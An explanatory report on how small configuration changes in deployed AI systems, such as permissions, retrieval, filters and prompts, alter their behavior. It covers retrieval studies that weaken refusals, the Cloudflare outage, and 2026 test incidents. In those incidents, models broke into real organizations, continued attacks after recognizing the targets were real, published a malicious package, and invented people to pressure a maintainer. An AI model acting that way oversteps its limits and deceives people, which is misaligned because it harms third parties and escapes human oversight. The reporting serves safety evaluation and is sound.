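# Small configuration changes with large behavioral effects in deployed AI systems

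## What is a configuration change in an AI system?

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the instructions, data connections, tools, filters and serving software through which people use it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The software around it has settings, such as which folders the model can read, whether it can send e-mail, and how strict the filter on its answers is. The operator, meaning the organization or team that runs the system, can change most of these settings in a few minutes without further training, and the same model may then behave quite differently.

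Configuration means the values that determine how a deployed system runs and that someone can change without retraining the model. The term comes from ordinary computing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a glossary entry, *configuration settings*, that covers the parameters of hardware, software or firmware that people can change and that affect a system's security or functionality. These include file and directory permissions, according to the copy of NIST's security control in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-6*. Permissions, the rules about which data, tools, networks or other programs a system may use, are therefore part of its configuration. AI systems add other items. An agent, for example, is a model that works in several steps and can call tools that act on other systems. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (Taparia, Sagar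 and Senanayake, 2026) describes configuring an agent as choosing its workflow, tools, prompts and token budget. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write.

Changing a model's weights is different from changing its configuration. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew within days for excessive flattery, came from new post-training and so changed the weights. OpenAI's first stopgap, described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), changed only the configuration by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every user's conversation. Choosing which version of a model the system calls is a borderline case. An operator can usually do this by editing one line of the configuration, but the next request goes to different weights, so a before-and-after comparison no longer isolates the effect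 of the settings.

### The path of a request

When an employee types a question into a chat window, the application sends it to the model as part of a longer list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, defines the roles as system (messages from OpenAI), developer (messages from the company that built the application), user, assistant (the model's replies) and tool. The application, not the model, sets these roles, along with settings such as the maximum length of a reply.

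The system prompt comes near the top of the list. (OpenAI calls an outside operator's system prompt a "developer message" and reserves the system role for itself.) The operator writes the system prompt within limits that the model's vendor sets. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes a layered arrangement in which operators can adjust the model's behavior within Anthropic's bounds, and users can adjust it further within the operator's. OpenAI similarly lets developers and users override most of its rules, which it treats as defaults, but not a small set of hard rules. These rankings of authority are training goals, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect them. OpenAI may also insert its own system messages, and developers may not know that these exist or what they contain.

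In retrieval, the software fetches documents from a database or the web and adds them to the model's input. Retrieval settings control which folders the search covers, whether it includes the open web, and how many documents it returns. The operator's IT staff and the folders' owners usually control these settings. A manager who shares a folder with "everyone" may give an assistant access to it without knowing that the assistant exists. The software also adds earlier turns of the conversation to the input, up to a limit. ChatGPT shortens a long history, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain in the input.

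The model then produces a reply. Settings at this stage include the maximum length, the temperature (how random the choice of each token is) and, on many recent models, the reasoning effort (roughly how much reasoning the model produces before it answers). The vendor decides which settings exist and the operator picks their values, though some products let the user choose.

The model's reply may be a call to one of the tools listed in a system or developer message. The application then runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model marks its turn as finished. Some calls, such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file, are difficult or impossible to undo. Permissions cover which tools are on the list, which accounts they log in with, and whether a person has to approve each call. Operators set most of these permissions, but many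 agents leave the approvals to the user. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle approval requests, cites a comparison of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, who found that people often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automatic decisions by a language model.

An output filter is a separate rule or classifier that checks what the model produces and can block, change or record it. A classifier typically scores each text, and the filter acts when the score exceeds a threshold. Microsoft's cloud service uses severity levels instead of a continuous score. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the service's classifiers sort violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content into four levels (safe, low, medium and high), and the filters block medium and high by default. Any customer can change that threshold, but customers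 need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or set it to "annotate only", which labels content without blocking it.

In practice, control over filters is less centralized than the approval rule suggests. A programmer can override the deployment's filter for a single request by naming a different one in the request's header. Filters can also act at several points. For agents, Microsoft offers four: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Filters set on an agent fully replace those set on its underlying model, so a strict setting on the model has no effect if the agent's setting is lax.

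Last, the system may write a log. Amazon's Bedrock service can record the time of each call, the caller's identity, the model, and the full input and output text, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Logging is off by default, and even when the operator turns it on, it does not record calls that reach the models through certain other network addresses.

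### A help-desk assistant

In a hypothetical company, employees ask a help-desk assistant about passwords, laptops and software licences. The assistant is an agent that searches the company's IT guides, answers questions and can draft an e-mail to a technician. It has eight settings.

| Setting | Value | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Readable folders | "IT guides" only | Retrieval |
| Web access | Off | Retrieval |
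| E-mail sending | Drafts only; the employee presses "send" | Tool calls |
| Filter threshold | Blocks answers that score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Output filter |
| Filter logging | On; one entry per blocked answer | Log |
| System prompt | 300 words, including "Answer only questions about IT support" | Model input |
| Reasoning effort | Medium | Model |
| Conversation memory | Off; each conversation starts empty | Model input |

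The company's IT team controls all eight. In a larger firm, one department would probably control the folders, another the e-mail account, and a security team the filter, and quite possibly nobody would be aware of all eight.

### When is an effect large?

To call an effect large, someone has to name a behavior and measure it twice. Let *B* be the stated behavior. It could be the refusal rate (the share of a given set of requests that the system declines), the share of tasks it completes, the number of records it discloses, or the number of actions it takes. The effect of moving from configuration *c*₁ to configuration *c*₂ is then

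*B*(*c*₂) − *B*(*c*₁),

with the same model and the same test requests on both sides. Suppose the help-desk assistant declines 6 of 200 ordinary questions with its threshold at 0.5, and 50 of 200 with the threshold at 0.2. The refusal rate has gone from 3% to 25%, an effect of 22 percentage points. Whether that is large depends on what it costs, and here one employee in four gets no answer to an ordinary question. A setting for which a small edit can change behavior in a way that matters to users, to third parties or to security is a high-impact setting, and ranking settings by impact takes measurements of this sort.

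Published differences of this kind can be substantial. Taparia and colleagues trained a small policy to pick a configuration for each query. It succeeded on 18.0% of tasks in an airline customer-service benchmark, compared with 9.0% for tool-using models with the same budget. Refusal rates can differ even more. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate the reliability of a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. The model refused in all 15 runs through the web interface, but through the API (the interface for programmers) the same version returned a score of 25 every time. Because the study compared two whole products, it doesn't show which setting caused the difference.

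A single run per configuration is weak evidence. In the same study, GPT-5.1 Chat refused on some runs and returned a score near 17 on others, even with its temperature at zero. *RefusalBench* (2026), which measures refusals on biology prompts, has a sounder design because it uses five trials for each combination of prompt, model and system prompt. One variant omits the system prompt, and another includes the words "When in doubt, refuse." Under a neutral system prompt, the five models refused between 0.4% (Amazon Nova Pro) and 78.3% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the benign prompts. These baselines leave little room for a configuration change to raise Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate and almost none to lower Amazon Nova Pro's.

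The size of a setting's effect also depends on the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a test of three models, each with fixed weights, in four scaffolds (a scaffold is the set of instructions and program code around a model). One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on one quality of interaction to the top of the scale but had no detectable effect on GPT-4o. The test had 180 observations, about 15 per combination of model and scaffold if the split was even, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on GPT-4o. Still, an operator can't assume that an effect measured on one model will be the same size on another. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) similarly argues that reporting a single headline rate without the model version and configuration understates how much behavior varies.

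### Why the length of an edit says little

The effect of a configuration change depends on what the software and the model do with the changed value and on how many requests it applies to, not on how many characters change. Changing the help-desk assistant's readable folder from "/IT guides" to "/" removes only nine characters but lets the assistant read the whole company drive. Rewriting all 300 words of the system prompt in a friendlier tone might barely change the refusal rate or the number of solved tickets.

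*SpecPath* (2026), a study of coding agents, measured a small average effect from a long edit. Paraphrasing the specification that the agent worked from changed one outcome rate by −3.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −10.9 to +5.6. The interval includes zero, but it also includes a drop of ten points. *SpecPath* concludes that presenting the same specification in an equivalent way can still change which individual runs succeed.

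Changing the wording of the prompt had a much larger effect in *Augur* (2026), which describes a system for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes. With the same weights and scoring code, one fine-tuned model scored 0% under a generic prompt and 73% under the deployed application's prompt, though the test had only 11 cases, of which it got eight right. Much of the gap came from format, because under the generic prompt the models proposed actions such as "rollback" that were not among the five answers the scoring code accepted. This would still be a complete failure for an application that reads the model's output automatically, and nobody could have predicted it from the lengths of the two prompts.

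### Four kinds of configuration fault

NIST defines *misconfiguration* broadly, as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. It helps an operator to ask how the wrong value got there, which requires a record of the right one. NIST calls such a record a *baseline configuration*, a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on and may change only through a change-control procedure.

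A *deliberate change* is an intentional edit to the baseline. It goes wrong when it has an effect the person making it did not foresee. For example, the help-desk team lowers the filter threshold to 0.2 after a complaint about a rude answer, and ordinary questions start to fail.

An *accidental change* is one where nobody decided on the new value. For example, an engineer copies a test configuration into the live system, including its longer list of readable folders, or forgets to remove a filter override from a request header after debugging.

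An *unsafe default* is a risky setting that has been in place since installation. For example, Microsoft's shield against indirect attacks is off by default in the content-filter settings described above. In these attacks, third parties hide malicious instructions in documents that the model will read. Leaving the shield off is a reasonable default for a system that reads no outside documents, but a poor one for a system that does. Defaults matter because people keep them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) tested agents on recommended default settings wherever possible, because a typical user would deploy those, and argues that a system should be secure without special configuration.

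The remaining kind is a *setting that does not do what its label says*. For example, according to Microsoft's instructions for its older portal, a filter set to "High" alone blocks only the most severe content, which makes it the loosest threshold. Microsoft's newer documentation gives contradictory descriptions of "High" in the same table row, as flagging only the most severe content and as the most restrictive level. Kumar (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, tested the filter and reported that "High" blocked more and "Low" let more through, though this is one customer's test on one date. A setting can also work in one place and fail in another. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that his filter triggered in the test window but not when an agent called the same model. *Don't Let AI Agents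 YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user reports of agent permission settings that had no effect.

These faults need different checks. Comparing the live values with the baseline will reveal an accidental change. It won't reveal a bad deliberate change or an unsafe default in the baseline, because in both cases the live value matches the record. It also won't reveal a misleading label, because the stored value is the one the operator chose. To find out whether "High" means strict or loose, someone has to send the filter a mildly violent text and see whether it gets through. The text has to be mild because the filter would block a severe one under either meaning.

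## What do experiments show when a model is given access to more data?

Two of the help-desk assistant's eight settings, its readable folders and its web access, determine what data the model can see. Researchers have mostly tested this kind of change by turning on retrieval for a model that previously answered from its weights alone. They then check whether it answers ordinary questions better and whether it still declines harmful or prejudiced requests. Retrieval usually improves the ordinary answers, but it also makes many models refuse harmful requests less often. The drop in refusals ranges from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the retrieved pages are about the subject of the request.

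### Five models with and without retrieval

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and four small open models: Qwen2.5-3B, LLaMA3.2-3B, Gemma3-4B and Mistral0.3-7B, where "3B" means three billion weights. Each model answered the same requests on its own, as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and as an agent that could search the open web. The team built the web agent on two software frameworks, Agno and AutoGen. For the open models, they also tested "uncensored" versions, which other developers had made by removing the internal signal that leads the model to refuse. These versions give a rough idea of how a model behaves when its refusal training no longer works.

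Two sets of requests tested for bias, with 538 questions adapted from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, and 424 from the discrimination category of AIR-Bench 2024. Two more tested for harm, with 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest and 250 harmful web tasks from SafeArena. A judge model, Prometheus-7B-v2.0, graded the replies against written rubrics. The team checked its grades by hand on 50 replies per category and reported Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.79 for refusals, 0.86 for bias and 0.75 for harm. The judge and the hand check therefore agreed well, but 50 replies are too few to show whether the judge erred slightly more often on agents than on plain models.

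The table gives a selection of the refusal rates, with 95% confidence intervals. The web column is for the Agno agent.

| Model and request set | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Wikipedia with safety prompt | Open web | "Uncensored", no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, BBQ (bias) | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.46 ± 0.07 | 0.74 ± 0.06 |
| Gemma, BBQ (bias) | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.52 ± 0.07 | 0.63 ± 0.07 | 0.53 ± 0.07 | 0.75 ± 0.06 |
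| Qwen, XSTest (harm) | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.68 ± 0.09 | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.55 ± 0.09 | 0.06 ± 0.04 |
| Mistral, SafeArena (harm) | 0.86 ± 0.08 | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 0.70 ± 0.11 | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 0.46 ± 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini, XSTest (harm) | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.06 | 0.76 ± 0.07 | 0.89 ± 0.05 | not available |

Without a safety prompt, the agent refused less than the plain model in all 60 comparisons, which covered five models, four request sets and three agents. Some of the drops are small (GPT-4o-mini went from 0.65 to 0.58 on AIR-Bench with web access, and the intervals overlap), but chance would not produce a drop in every comparison.

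Yu and colleagues also claim that refusals fall further as access gets broader, but their table supports this claim much less strongly. On the Agno framework, the web agent refused less than the Wikipedia agent in 12 of 20 cases, more in seven, and equally often in one. The intervals don't overlap in just two of the 20 cases, both for Qwen on the bias sets. Most of the drop seems to come from adding any retrieval at all. Similarly, in a separate test on LLaMA, one retrieved document lowered refusals noticeably, and up to ten documents in each of four rounds of searching lowered them only slightly more. Limiting an assistant to Wikipedia may therefore not preserve its refusals.

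Another claim is that agents built on ordinary models "often" behave less safely than uncensored models without retrieval. Refusal rates support this for some models on the bias sets. The LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral agents all refused fewer BBQ questions than their uncensored versions did without retrieval. On the harm sets, no agent in the main experiment refused less than its uncensored counterpart, and Qwen agents refused far more (at least 55% of XSTest prompts, compared with 6% for the uncensored model). The one exception was in a side experiment, where a LLaMA agent that searched Wikipedia by similarity of meaning refused 36% of SafeArena tasks, compared with 54% for the uncensored model. That result was reported without uncertainty intervals.

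The safety prompt asked the agent to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before searching, and to check its answer afterwards. Yu and colleagues' conclusion that such prompts fail is too harsh for some models. With the prompt, LLaMA's Wikipedia agent recovered nearly all of its lost refusals on BBQ. Gemma's recovered only a quarter of them, Qwen's web agent stayed at 0.43 on AIR-Bench, and GPT-4o-mini's Wikipedia agent refused less on XSTest than it had without the prompt. The team didn't give the safety prompt to the plain models, so it isn't clear whether the prompt counteracts something about retrieval or just makes any model more cautious.

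### Separating the data from the way it arrives

Turning retrieval on in this experiment changed several settings at once. The plain model received only the request, while the agent's framework added a list of tools and its own instructions to search, read and summarize. Yu and colleagues suggest that such instructions may steer a model towards finishing the task and away from judging whether it should. If so, the changed prompt caused some of the lost refusals, which would have occurred without any new data. One could test this by running the same agent with the same instructions and giving it irrelevant pages. Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents and the accuracy of the search, but not the subject of the pages.

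Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, did vary the subject. They collected 1,405 real web pages to go with 320 harmful requests. A model rated each page for relevance and for stance, which ranged from opposing the harmful act to supplying what the request asked for. They then kept the pairing of pages and requests fixed and changed only how the page reached the model. They tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and its scores agreed fairly well with a human annotator's (kappa 0.74) and closely with a second judge model's (0.89).

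| What the model received | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| The request with a relevant page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| The request, after which the model fetched the page with a tool | 2.66 |
| The page, fetched in an earlier harmless turn, and then the request | 2.44 |
| Tool fetch, only pages that oppose the harmful act | 2.25 |
| Tool fetch, only pages on an unrelated subject | 1.72 |

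Pasting the page into the prompt raised the average score by 0.67 points over the request alone. Fetching the page with a tool instead added another 0.19, for a total rise of 0.86, but only five of the eight models scored higher with the tool than with the pasted page. The other three scored slightly lower, by amounts that could be chance. The content of the page therefore seems to matter considerably more than how it is delivered.

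The timing of the fetch also has some effect. The mean score was 0.22 lower when the model fetched the page in an earlier, harmless turn than when it did so in response to the harmful request, and the drop was statistically significant for seven of the eight models. Nawal and colleagues call this "commitment bias", meaning that a model that has already acted on a request is less likely to refuse it. Adding a harmless turn without a fetch produced only about 35% of the drop, so the longer conversation doesn't explain most of it.

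The test with unrelated pages comes closest to the comparison missing from the earlier study. The tool, instructions and harmful requests were the same, and the mean score was slightly below that of the request alone. For these eight models, then, the tool and its instructions do not raise harm by themselves. However, the request required an answer based on the page, so a model given an irrelevant page could easily decline for reasons unrelated to safety.

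### Pages that warn against harm

The most surprising result in the table is that pages opposing the harmful act, such as safety warnings and fact-checks, raised the mean score from 1.80 to 2.25, the 25% rise that Nawal and colleagues report. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat without a page, but wrote one when given an emergency plan for handling such threats.

The 25% rise in the average score may well be an overestimate, though the direction is believable for most of the models. The rise was statistically reliable in five of the eight models, and Gemma-3-12B scored slightly lower with the warning pages than without them. For all four Qwen models, the gap between the averages is larger than the upper limit of its own confidence interval. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has a gap of 0.93 and an interval from 0.33 to 0.77. Perhaps the intervals cover a somewhat different set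 of requests. The midpoints of the eight intervals average 0.26 points, which would be a rise of about 14%.

The warning pages mostly didn't contain the harmful details. In tests on two Qwen models, between 88% and 90% of the three-word sequences in the harmful replies were absent from the page. Nawal and colleagues think a page on the subject activates related knowledge the model already has. They tested this by estimating the probability that a reply would open with a refusal. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 83% with no page and 18% with a warning page. When they replaced the page's words about the harmful subject with neutral ones but kept its warnings, the probability rose to 65%. The measure is crude because it counts openings as common as "I" as refusals, but a shift this large is hard to explain if the subject of the page makes no difference.

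An earlier, larger experiment found the same general pattern. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which supplied five paragraphs from Wikipedia. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled the answers safe or unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave clearly more unsafe answers with RAG. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

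Unsafe documents explain only a small part of that rise, because just 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained one. When Llama-3-8B received only safe documents, 7.9% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 31.5% when at least one document was unsafe. About 82% of the unsafe answers, which made up 9.2% of all answers, therefore followed safe documents. In a sample of these, An and colleagues found that models sometimes put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a text about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases the models drew on their own knowledge even though the prompt told them to use only the documents.

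These percentages don't isolate the effect of the documents, because the instruction changed along with them, as it did in the study by Yu and colleagues. The list of unsafe categories also includes unauthorized legal advice and tailored financial advice, which some operators would be happy for their assistants to give.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) repeated part of this work with tighter control over the documents. It gave five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a Wikipedia article containing the answer, articles on the same subject without the answer, and random articles. Every model gave harmful answers most often when the article contained the answer, and least often with random articles. On-topic articles without the answer clearly increased harmful answers only for Qwen-2.5-7B. Phi-4 gave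 slightly more, and Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave about as many as they did without documents, or fewer.

The choice of models explains much of the apparent failure to replicate the effect of harmless pages. This experiment and the one with warning pages had three models in common and got the same result for each, although different teams ran them with different pages, questions and judges. Qwen2.5-7B became clearly more harmful with on-topic pages that didn't help with the request, while Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B showed no reliable change. The study by An and colleagues fits less well, because Llama-3-8B became more harmful there and its close successor Llama-3.1-8B did not in these two experiments. The successor's training may have improved, or some of the documents labelled safe may have contained answers that the classifiers missed.

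Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran each question only once, and their three safety classifiers agreed only moderately in most pairings (kappa between 0.47 and 0.66). Small differences in their results, such as the one for Phi-4, are therefore weak evidence.

### The trade-off between usefulness and refusals

Operators turn retrieval on because it improves answers. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, LLaMA's answers to questions based on Wikipedia rose from 2.15 ± 0.21 to 2.95 ± 0.19 on a five-point quality scale when the model could search Wikipedia. On questions based on web pages, the score rose from 3.30 to 3.59 or 3.68, depending on the framework. With the same Wikipedia access, LLaMA's refusals on BBQ fell from 80% to 50%. The team measured answer quality only for LLaMA, so it is unknown whether the harms retrieval caused in the other models came with better answers.

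The two effects are difficult to separate because both depend on relevance. A search tool is useful when it finds pages relevant to the question, but those pages also weaken refusals. Nawal and colleagues tested some common ways of processing pages before the model reads them. Replacing full pages with summaries still left the mean harm score 0.58 above its level without retrieval, and using short passages chosen by relevance left it 0.88 above. A classifier that screened the pages flagged only 39.4% of those that directly answered a harmful request.

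A drop in refusals is not always harmful, however. Yu and colleagues shortened the BBQ questions so that a search engine could handle them, and one of the shortened questions is whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. An agent that looks up employment statistics and reports them has refused less but has arguably done its job. The bias scores have a similar problem, since the rubric gives high marks for reflecting on stereotypes, and a bare statistic doesn't do that. The drops on XSTest and SafeArena are therefore better evidence of harm than the larger drops on BBQ.

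Some refusals also reflect a model's failure to find information rather than caution about safety. In the study by An and colleagues, Gemma-7B was among the safest models with retrieval, giving unsafe answers in 2.2% of cases when the documents were safe. But it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, while the other ten models refused less than 5%. It often refused because it failed to find the relevant passage.

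Indira Saravanan and Fraser likewise separated refusals on safety grounds from refusals for lack of information, and found more of the second kind when the articles were irrelevant. A refusal for lack of information lasts only until somebody adds the right document. If the help-desk assistant declines to explain how to get around the company's login checks because no guide describes it, a carelessly filed security report could change the answer without anyone editing a setting.

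The trade-off is steeper for some models than for others. In the study by An and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy on harmless questions (77.8%), and its rate of unsafe answers rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% when it was given safe documents. GPT-4o's accuracy was 70.8%, and its rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4%. A model can evidently read documents well and still decline harmful requests, so the choice of model affects how much safety an operator loses by turning on retrieval.

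### From small open models to commercial systems

Most of these results come from models with fewer than 15 billion weights, and there is good reason to expect smaller effects in larger ones. Yu and colleagues tested Gemma in four sizes. On XSTest, Wikipedia access lowered the refusal rate by 31 percentage points in the 1B model (from 0.99 to 0.68) and by 6 points in the 27B model (from 1.00 to 0.94). On SafeArena, the drop was 58 points in the 1B model and 21 points in the 27B model. They correctly stress that a gap remains at every size, but it is much smaller in the largest model.

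Nawal and colleagues tried the warning pages on six models accessed through commercial services. The mean harm score rose by 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. Many operators would not notice the three smallest increases. The average increase for the eight open models was 0.45. Fetching the page in an earlier turn had made most of the open models less harmful, but it made DeepSeek-V3 more harmful.

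One commercial agent did refuse much less often than a plain model. OpenAI's Operator, which browses the web for its user, refused 42% of the BBQ questions, while the plain model refused 92%. On the XSTest prompts, Operator refused 79% and the plain model 97%. Operator is a whole product, not just a plain model with retrieval added, so retrieval may explain only part of the difference.

The tests also differ from real use in ways that could raise or lower the measured rates. In the main experiment by Nawal and colleagues, the request always came with a page to read. When the models could choose whether to search, 10 of 11 searched on at least 5% of the harmful requests, but only 6 searched on more than about a quarter. A model that declines before searching never reads the page that might have changed its answer. Real deployments may also have output filters, which the main experiments left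 out.

None of the four studies tested a frontier model released in 2026. The older results suggest that an operator should expect retrieval to weaken refusals somewhat, but should not use results from a 3B model to estimate by how much. Before turning on web access for the help-desk assistant, the IT team could run the same ordinary and harmful requests with access off and then on. A third run, in which the search tool returns only unrelated pages, would help show whether a change in refusals comes from the content of the pages or from the tool and its instructions.

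## What have wrong permissions done in real systems?

In the retrieval experiments, researchers widened a model's access on purpose and measured the effects. In live systems, people usually find out what a permission does after something breaks, and then have to work out the cause from logs. The best-documented cases are an outage at Cloudflare in November 2025 and a series of intrusions by Anthropic's models during security tests in 2026. In both cases, the permission did damage only in combination with other problems. At Cloudflare, a program relied on the old permissions. In Anthropic's tests, the prompt described the network incorrectly, and the models mostly carried on when they saw evidence of the error.

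### A database permission that broke a bot detector

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score every request, and websites use the scores to block automated traffic. The model's inputs, called features, are traits of a request that help predict whether a program sent it. A configuration file lists the features. Because bot operators change their methods quickly, Cloudflare rebuilds this file from a database every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network.

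On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions set off what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019. The change affected only what database users could see when they listed tables and columns, and did not alter the model.

The database splits its tables across many servers. Users query a combined table in a database called "default", and the software collects the rows from the pieces, which are in a second database called "r0". Users could already reach r0 indirectly, through a shared system account. Cloudflare's engineers wanted these inner queries to run under each user's own account, so that they could set limits for each user and keep one bad query from affecting others. At 11:05 UTC, they made the users' access to r0 explicit. From then on, a user who asked for a list of columns also saw the ones in r0.

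The program that built the feature file requested the name and type of every column in one table, but its query didn't specify a database. Before the permissions change, this made no difference because only one copy of the table was visible. Afterwards, the reply also included the columns from the copy in the r0 database, and the program wrote the duplicates into the file as additional features.

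The bot-detection software reserves memory for features in advance and accepts at most 200. Cloudflare was using about 60, so the limit looked ample. The published figures don't fully explain how the file exceeded it. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but that would give only about 120 features, and passing 200 would take more than a tripling. Elsewhere the company says the rows "more than" doubled, which is consistent with an increase that large.

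Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that receives visitors' requests and passes them on, and the old and new versions failed in different ways. The new version checked the number of features, got an error that the code couldn't handle at that point, and crashed, so visitors saw an error page. The old version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Websites with rules to block bots would have blocked many genuine visitors, while websites that didn't use the score were unaffected.

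Both versions of the proxy received the same faulty file, but because their code differed, one crashed and the other returned wrong scores. The crash did more damage overall. During the repair, Cloudflare moved two of its own services back to an older version of the proxy because the effects there were smaller. But a wrong score is harder to notice than a crash, since the system keeps returning numbers in the expected format. Similarly, a help-desk assistant that has lost access to half its guides could keep responding politely while giving worse answers.

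The outage also spread to products unrelated to bots, including a storage service and a service that logs employees in to company applications, because both sent their traffic through the same proxy. Most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page relied on another affected product, which checks that visitors are human. People who had already logged in to their company applications could keep using them.

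The engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, which would normally limit the damage but here made the fault harder to understand. Every five minutes, the system generated a new file that was right or wrong depending on which part of the database cluster ran the query, and the whole network recovered or failed with it. This pattern and an unrelated failure of the company's status page led the team to suspect an attack at first. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after the team stopped producing new files and sent out an old one.

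Of the four kinds of fault described earlier, this was a deliberate change with an unforeseen effect. The new permission gave users a more accurate picture of what they could access, so a reviewer who looked only at the permission would have had little reason to object. The weaknesses were in a query written on the assumption that users would never see the second database, and in a proxy that couldn't handle a long file.

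A similar fault could bring down a system with no machine learning model in it. But many AI systems build their inputs from whatever data their account can access, so the contents of a folder shared with "everyone" can end up in an assistant's answers.

### Test machines with an open connection

Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organizations through a connection that both the company and its contractor thought was closed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that the break-ins happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises. In these exercises, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve hidden information, the flag. AI companies use them to measure a model's hacking ability before releasing it. The models therefore ran without the filters that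 normally block hacking, although they had been through their usual safety training.

An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines could reach the internet. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. A model that couldn't find the flag in the intended place could therefore search real systems for it, while still instructed to attack and told that it was in a simulation.

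On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic then looked for similar cases by reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Six of the runs had led to intrusions, four of them at the same organization.

The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that it had reached a real system, but continued the attack. In two of them, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. It gained access to several hundred rows of the company's live data, which Anthropic considered the most serious impact of the three incidents.

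Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Early in the run, the model reasoned that this would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if the internet was real. It then dismissed that possibility, partly because the system clocks showed 2026, and did not reconsider it. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

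The third model, an unreleased research model, lost contact with its target partway through the exercise. It then attacked a company it thought was part of a simulation. When it recognized that the company was real, it stopped without being told to.

Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately, since the research model was the newest of the three, but warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Replays described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) support that caution. Researchers restarted the research model from the point where it had recognized the real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of the replays, so its good behavior in the original run may have been mostly luck.

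The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognized that the task was impossible and tried to quit, but a second configuration error had disabled the command for quitting. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also found the open connection, broke into an outside organization's machine and read one person's private information. This incident brought the total to seven runs and four models.

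The broken quit command may have mattered a great deal. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with the same network and model weights, but added an instruction that the model could abandon an impossible task without penalty. In every replay, the model abandoned the task within four turns of finding its target gone.

### Internet access on purpose

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran similar exercises with internet access deliberately switched on, to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also disabled the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

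In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had chosen its network permission setting, so this was closer to an unsafe default than to an accident like the one in Anthropic's tests. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. The same setting now had a larger effect because the model weights had changed.

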